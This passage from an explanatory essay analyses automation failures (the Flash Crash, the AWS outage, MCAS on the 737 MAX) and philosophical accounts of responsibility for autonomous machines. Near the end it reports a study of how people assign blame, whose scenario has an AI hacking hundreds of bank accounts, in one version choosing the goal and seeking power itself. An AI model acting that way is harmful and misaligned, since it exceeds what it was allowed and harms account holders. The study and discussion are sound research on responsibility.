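A program can also have a large effect because of how other programs respond to it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reported on this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

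The European debt crisis had already strained the market. In the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, the value of waiting buy orders had fallen by 55% since the early morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held.

The program was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The same company had made a similar sale earlier, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while this entire sale took about 20 minutes.

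| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to what they hold; the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
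| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising rapidly |

The selling program used trading volume as feedback, which was the wrong measure. Its designers could reasonably expect high volume to mean that there were plenty of buyers, but on 6 May volume was high partly because high-frequency traders' programs were rapidly passing the same contracts to one another. The selling program responded to the high volume by selling faster.

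A simplified model shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose that other people trade $B$ contracts a minute for unrelated reasons, that the program sells $x_n$ in minute $n$, and that each contract it sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute, including the first sale. Then

$$
x_{n+1} = 0.09\,(B + m x_n).
$$

If $B$ is 10,000 and nobody resells the contracts, $m$ is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, it settles at about 1,960. If each changes hands 12 times, it never settles, because each minute's sales generate enough trading to make the program sell even more in the next. The real market was more complicated, but the program's sales did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes and the other 40,000 in about six.

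The quantity sold can't by itself explain the crash, because the program sold those last 40,000 contracts while the price was mostly recovering. The number of buyers had changed. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An order to sell 1,000 contracts could have used up nearly all the waiting buy orders at that moment, but hardly any that morning. In terms of the estimate, the effect of each operation had become much larger.

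People had little time to intervene. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the last part of the fall took 15 seconds. The company had chosen a program that would keep selling regardless of the price, so within a few minutes someone would have had to notice the fall, suspect that the program was contributing to it and stop the program.

The safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange acted on the same time scale as the trading programs. It automatically paused trading for five seconds to prevent further falls, and during the pause some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. Minutes of a joint advisory committee of the SEC and CFTC (2010) record the exchange's view that the pause was part of the reason for the recovery. The exchange had an interest in saying so, and we can't test what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is consistent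 with its view. The safeguard was another prearranged rule and needed no goals to help.

Pauses had a very different effect on individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. These pauses took many of the remaining buyers out of the market but, unlike a pause of the whole market, did not stop the sellers. Some shares then sold for a penny each, because the only offers left were at placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

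Experts disagree about whether the selling program deserves most of the attention. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they report that the most active of these traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This supports the view that the crash came from the interaction, since the same pattern of trading can help drive prices down on a chaotic day without doing so on a calm one.

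### Shared dependence: the AWS outage

A system doesn't need to be fast to have large effects if enough other systems depend on one of its operations. On the night of 19 October 2025, automated software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, left a single record empty. Services in AWS's Northern Virginia region had problems for the next fourteen and a half hours. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

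The record belonged to DNS, the system computers use to look up one another's addresses. It listed the addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need frequent updates as machines fail or new ones become available. Updating them by hand would be impractical.

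Two kinds of program shared the work. The Planner monitored the machines and regularly produced a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of a program called the Enactor then put the plans into effect. They worked independently so that the others could continue if one failed. The failure happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and started applying it.
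2. Unusual delays held this Enactor up while the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere and began deleting very old plans.
4. The first Enactor reached the main DynamoDB record and replaced the newer plan with its own. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so the result of the check was now out of date.
5. The second Enactor deleted the first one's plan because it was so old. This removed every address from the record.

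Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which program reaches a step first. Each Enactor followed its rule correctly. The system also had feedback, but one crucial piece of it was out of date. The three copies were meant to make the system more reliable, but this failure could happen only because there was more than one.

People had to repair the automation's mistake, because deleting the active plan had left the system in a state that blocked every later update. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure. A delay of a few minutes in stopping the Enactors would have made little difference, because they had done their damage almost immediately. In a failure like this, how quickly people can repair the result matters more than how quickly they can stop the system.

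The effects continued after the repair. Another AWS system tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It depended on DynamoDB, so it gradually lost its links to many of those servers during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to restore so many links at once that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines running the system.

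Later that morning, a program that checked the health of network equipment began testing new machines before their network connections were ready. It took healthy equipment out of service, put it back when the next test succeeded, and then took it out again. The feedback was up to date but misleading, because a failed test no longer meant that the equipment was broken. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal of capacity, and the connection errors stopped.

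Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks could automatically remove. That limit reduces what the program can do before someone notices a problem, though it doesn't make a misleading health check less likely.

### Authority over a physical process: the Boeing 737 MAX

In the cases so far, people were slow to intervene or didn't know what to do. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 intervened within seconds and did so more than 20 times. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, still crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

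They were fighting MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS was supposed to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the nose seemed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

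This is normally a closed loop. Pushing the nose down reduces the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS stops when the sensor registers the smaller angle. But MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. Indonesian investigators found in their 2019 final report that the sensor on Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Pushing the nose down could not bring such a reading back to normal in ordinary flight, so MCAS kept acting on a problem that didn't exist.

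The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column. This interrupted MCAS, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again. In the estimate, the time to stop MCAS therefore runs until someone disabled it, not until the pilots first reacted.

They did have a way to disable it. A day earlier, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew to Jakarta, using a hand wheel to adjust the stabiliser. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to unwanted MCAS activation without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. So the tests left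 out the other warnings, which would compete for the pilots' attention.

Knowing about the switch wasn't always enough either. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar sensor failure. By the time the crew switched off the motor, MCAS had already put the aircraft in a position that was difficult to recover from. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the crew then couldn't move the stabiliser adequately by hand. The motor's power later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

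MCAS was weakly autonomous between the pilots' corrections, but it couldn't steer the aircraft, plan a route or learn from being overruled 20 times. It could still have large effects because it controlled one surface on the tail.

### Benefit: automatic ground collision avoidance

A system can also save lives by acting faster than a person. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot isn't pulling up, Auto GCAS rolls it upright, pulls it out of the dive and then returns control to the pilot.

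Fighter pilots can lose consciousness during hard turns. A jet at 2,500 metres that is losing 250 metres every second will hit the ground in ten seconds. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, who was flying another aircraft, noticed in time and repeatedly told him over the radio to recover, but couldn't move the student's controls. Auto GCAS, which could move them, pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

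By the early 2020s, the system had been credited with saving at least ten pilots. This count depends on judging what would have happened without the system. A pilot might occasionally have recovered unaided at the last moment, though that is hardly plausible for one who was unconscious in a steep dive.

Like MCAS, Auto GCAS follows prearranged rules and can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval. But its designers ranked avoiding a collision third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would normally have acted already, and the pilot can override it. Because it waits so long, a slight error in the map or the predicted path may leave the aircraft too low to recover.

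## Who answers for what a weakly autonomous system does?

Suppose the hose comes off an irrigation timer's valve while the owner is on holiday, and after a few mornings the water floods a neighbour's cellar. The timer caused the flood, but blaming a timer makes no sense, and no person chose to flood the cellar. The manufacturer made a timer that works properly, the owner chose to water a lawn, and the house-sitter, who could have turned off the tap, never went into the garden.

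The timer wouldn't deserve blame even if it were an agent. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts for a purpose, but on the standard view it isn't blameworthy, because it can't deliberate rationally about what it ought to do or recognise moral requirements.

The neighbour might want someone to blame, an explanation, money for the damage, or a repair that stops it happening again. Different people can be responsible for each. An insurer, for example, can pay for a flood that was nobody's fault. Part of the disagreement about responsibility for machines comes from treating these demands as one.

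### Control and knowledge

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the particular facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.

On his account, a machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to do that.

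When a system runs unattended, different people have different parts of the control and knowledge:

| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Fixed how the timer works, but can't alter it after selling it | Knows what it will do on any setting, but not where people will install it |
| Owner | Chose the place and the schedule, but can't reach the tap while away | Knows the garden, but not that the hose has come off |
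| House-sitter | Can turn off the tap at any time | Could discover the flood by looking, but hasn't looked |

A child steering a toy car can see where it is going and turn it, but nobody is watching the timer at six in the morning, ready to change what it does. Someone can still be responsible because of what happened earlier. If the owner noticed in June that the hose was loose, they knew about the problem and could have fixed it then. If the house-sitter had promised to check the garden, not knowing about the flood is no excuse.

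### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that looking back to earlier choices doesn't work for machines that learn while people use them. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. His argument is roughly:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it.
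2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer and operator can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So for some of its actions, it is unjust to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else is available.

This is the responsibility gap. Better engineering wouldn't remove it, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but that doesn't guarantee a short wait for a particular executive on a particular morning.

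An obvious objection is that whoever decided to install the machine can be responsible for mistakes they couldn't predict, just as someone who lets a half-trained dog loose in a park can be responsible for a bite without predicting whom it would bite. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer could be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. But he thinks society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like planetary exploration and automated diagnosis. If installing the machine was reasonable and everyone knew the risks, nobody deserves blame for deciding to install it either.

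That reply makes the gap look more like an ordinary accident. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. Matthias doesn't regard this case as a threat to morality or law. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a responsibility gap isn't necessarily a problem, and that autonomous systems needn't create one. A gap is more worrying if such accidents become common, or if the people they harm aren't the ones who benefit from the machines.

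### Prearranged operations

Matthias doesn't think conventional programs create a responsibility gap, because the programmer has written every statement, anyone can inspect the program, and its errors are always the programmer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view more broadly, saying that people become less responsible as technologies grow more complex and harder to control or intervene in directly. If a lack of direct control were enough to create a gap, even the timer would create one. Matthias's own version is more plausible because it doesn't find a gap in the timer's case, where the behaviour is easy to predict.

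But Matthias's claim about conventional programs is too strong, because an error can go unnoticed even when somebody could have found it, as Knight Capital's failure showed. One of his reasons for the loss of control doesn't depend on learning either. Like Wiener, he thinks that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast, and he mentions the computer that controls a nuclear power plant, which could follow fixed rules.

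So the knowledge condition can fail for prearranged operations too. But a prearranged rule existed beforehand, so somebody could have read or tested it, and not knowing what it would do is often a fault in itself. By contrast, the settings that stranded the executive didn't exist yet when the lift was sold.

This answer works best when one organisation controls all the programs. In the Flash Crash, many firms' programs affected one another, and no firm could test them all together. If every firm had taken reasonable care with its own program, there could have been a responsibility gap even without programs that learn.

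### The people behind the machine

Popa thinks the gap appears only because people look at a machine's operations and forget its purpose. In her view, AI systems pursue goals people gave them, so she asks what human goals a system was meant to serve and what other norms it shouldn't undermine.

She applies this to another of Matthias's cases, a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The robot was supposed to entertain children, but not at the expense of their safety, so its designers should have tested for this danger. People can see that the robot broke a norm without understanding how it learned to gallop. Responsibility can also extend to institutions that approve a system, or to a doctor who judges that a monitoring program suits a particular patient.

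This is a good account of who should fix the robot, but it is less convincing about blame. Matthias also imagines a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain by itself and falls into a hole. Popa says that the designers may not anticipate the first fall but should allow for it in future designs. That gives them a duty to improve the next rover, but it doesn't show that they are to blame for losing this one. She agrees with Matthias that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't fully control, so part of the gap he describes remains. She also doesn't say how to divide responsibility when many people share it.

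The philosopher Deborah Johnson has defended a similar view in several works. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that Johnson sees the intentions of the designer and the user behind everything a computer system does. She therefore calls such systems moral entities, because they can matter morally, but never moral agents. For example, a traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same function but aren't morally the same. Popa reports that in later work with Mario Verdicchio, Johnson says agency can involve designers, users and machines together, while responsibility always belongs to humans.

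Johnson's reason is that only humans freely choose how to act. Tollon objects that this assumes human decisions aren't determined by earlier events, which is controversial. He is right that a theory of responsibility for machines shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle that question. But Johnson's conclusion about timers and traffic lights doesn't need the assumption, because they can't understand a reason for acting differently. That would excuse them even if every human decision were determined too.

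### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders, whose criteria for agency are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, give machines a larger moral role. In their 2004 paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is morally accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action. It is responsible only if it is also a suitable target for praise or blame, which requires the right intentions and other mental states. They compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives but experience the work as a game. The dogs are therefore the source of something good without being morally responsible for it.

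People can respond to an accountable program without punishing it. They can monitor and modify it, disconnect it or delete it. This lets them treat the program's behaviour as wrong and stop it before they have found a human culprit, which is useful when the search might take months. (The timer isn't even accountable on this view, because it doesn't meet the criteria for agency. A thermostat that learns might be.)

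Johnson objects that Floridi and Sanders describe the system at a level that leaves out the people who designed it. A company could exploit this by announcing that it has deleted the accountable program, as if that settled the matter. Floridi and Sanders can reply that people may be responsible as well. But then it is unclear what calling the program accountable adds to saying that it caused the harm and needs fixing, since we also replace faulty brakes without calling them accountable.

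### When a robot might be a moral agent

John Sullins goes further in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person, if it meets three conditions:

- Autonomy: the robot isn't under the direct control of its programmers, operators or users.
- Intention: we can make sense of its behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm.
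- Responsibility: we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

The first condition uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, so the timer meets it, but the timer fails the other two because its schedule explains everything it does. Sullins thinks a sufficiently advanced robot that cares for the elderly might meet all three, if we could understand its behaviour only by supposing that it "believes" it has a duty to its patients. A simpler robot that turns patients every two hours would fail, since a fixed rule explains its behaviour just as well.

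But the last two conditions depend on which explanations we have. Suppose engineers don't understand why a care robot behaves as it does, and can explain its behavior only by mentioning duties. If they later found a simple rule that predicted everything it did, the robot would stop meeting the conditions, although nothing in it had changed. Sullins could require that no such rule exists, whether or not anyone has found it, but that would be much harder to establish. Either way, the standard view that Formosa and colleagues describe requires more, because the robot must actually be able to deliberate and identify moral requirements.

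### How much of this is about words?

Johnson and Sullins mean different things by "autonomy", so their claims about machines don't directly contradict each other. Johnson denies that machines can choose freely how to act, which is the sense of autonomy that Johnson thinks matters for morality. Sullins uses the word for the absence of direct control, and counts this towards a machine's moral agency.

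In an example from Tollon, someone programs the location of a strike into a military drone, which flies there and attacks without further help. The people there turn out to be civilians. Tollon argues that the drone was autonomous in the weak sense, but the error was human. The drone might seem responsible if, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote, autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand".

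Most of the disagreement about this drone disappears if we avoid the word "autonomous". Johnson and Sullins can agree that nobody steered it after take-off, and that it didn't consider whether the attack was right. The choice between "accountable" and "moral entity" also matters little here, since both terms describe something that can do harm but can't deserve blame. They would still disagree about the advanced care robot, however clearly they defined their terms, because Sullins would call it a moral agent and Johnson wouldn't.

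Tollon would prefer to drop the term even in its engineering sense. He points out that developers repeatedly take a system out of operation, fix it and run it again, so its successes belong partly to them. The system can still be weakly autonomous, because we can judge weak autonomy separately for each period of operation. But the interruptions matter for responsibility, because each one gives somebody another chance to find a fault.

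### How people assign causality and blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied whom people hold responsible. Participants from the UK and US read a story in which an AI system hacks into hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. Three groups, of 54, 56 and 52 people, read different versions. These add up to 162 people, although the reported number recruited is 159. Each participant rated the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less.

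| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the user asks for money and specifies the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52 | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| Medium: the user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| High: the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

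The effect size is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. An effect of 0.96 is large, and about 0.5 is moderate. Participants held the user more responsible when the user had chosen the hacking, and the AI more responsible when the AI had chosen it. Whether the AI also chose the goal did not significantly change how much they saw the AI as a cause.

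In all three versions, the AI did the hacking without anyone steering it, so it was weakly autonomous. Carro and Lagnado varied how much the user had specified beforehand. Their results suggest that people care less about whether a machine runs unattended than about who chose the harmful act.

But more than autonomy changed between the versions. The low version is the only one that calls the user "malicious" and the only one in which the user asks for a crime. This could explain much of the 37-point difference in how much blame the user received between the low and medium versions. In the high version, the AI also seeks power, which might make it seem more sinister. The study used a single fictional incident, and none of the versions involved a machine following a simple fixed rule.

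In a further experiment by the same researchers, an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed. Participants rated the human's blame at about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. Another experiment added a developer to the story who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not run them. Participants considered the developer a major cause and gave the user lower ratings than in the original story, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

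Blame also depended on how the story described the AI. When the medium version divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 in the original, even though the user had done the same thing. These ratings come from different groups of participants, but they suggest that describing the machinery in more detail can make the people involved seem less responsible.

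Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans causally responsible when the AI acted independently. This doesn't answer Matthias's claim that holding people responsible would sometimes be unjust. If he is right, people who blame the developer could be doing so unjustly.

### The penalty against Knight Capital

The law can assign responsibility without deciding whether a program is an agent. In October 2013, the SEC penalised Knight Capital over the accident with its order router, SMARS. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what SMARS did but charges only the firm.

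The main charge was that Knight had broken a rule, adopted in 2010, that requires brokers with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. For example, Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. According to the SEC, Knight had been violating the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the accident. The offence was therefore running such a system without adequate controls, which would have broken the rule even if SMARS had never failed.

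This largely avoids the problem of control and knowledge. Nobody at Knight knew in advance what SMARS would do on 1 August, but the firm could have checked its safeguards on any day before then. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to generate real price quotes, which cost nearly \$7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

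The order called Knight's violations wilful, which in US securities law means that a party knows what it is doing, whether or not it knows it is breaking a rule. Knight agreed to pay \$12 million, about 2.6% of what it had lost on the trades, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC also censured the firm. In its press release, the SEC called this its first enforcement action under the rule.

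A firm whose reasonable controls failed would presumably not have broken this rule, however much harm its program did. But the SEC also charged Knight under rules on short selling, which is selling shares that one doesn't own, and that charge didn't depend on whether Knight's controls were reasonable. SMARS had sent out many short sales without marking them as such or arranging to borrow the shares. The SEC treated these failures as Knight's own, although nobody at the firm had decided to make the sales. The \$12 million went to the US Treasury, so it didn't compensate the traders who had received worse prices because of SMARS.
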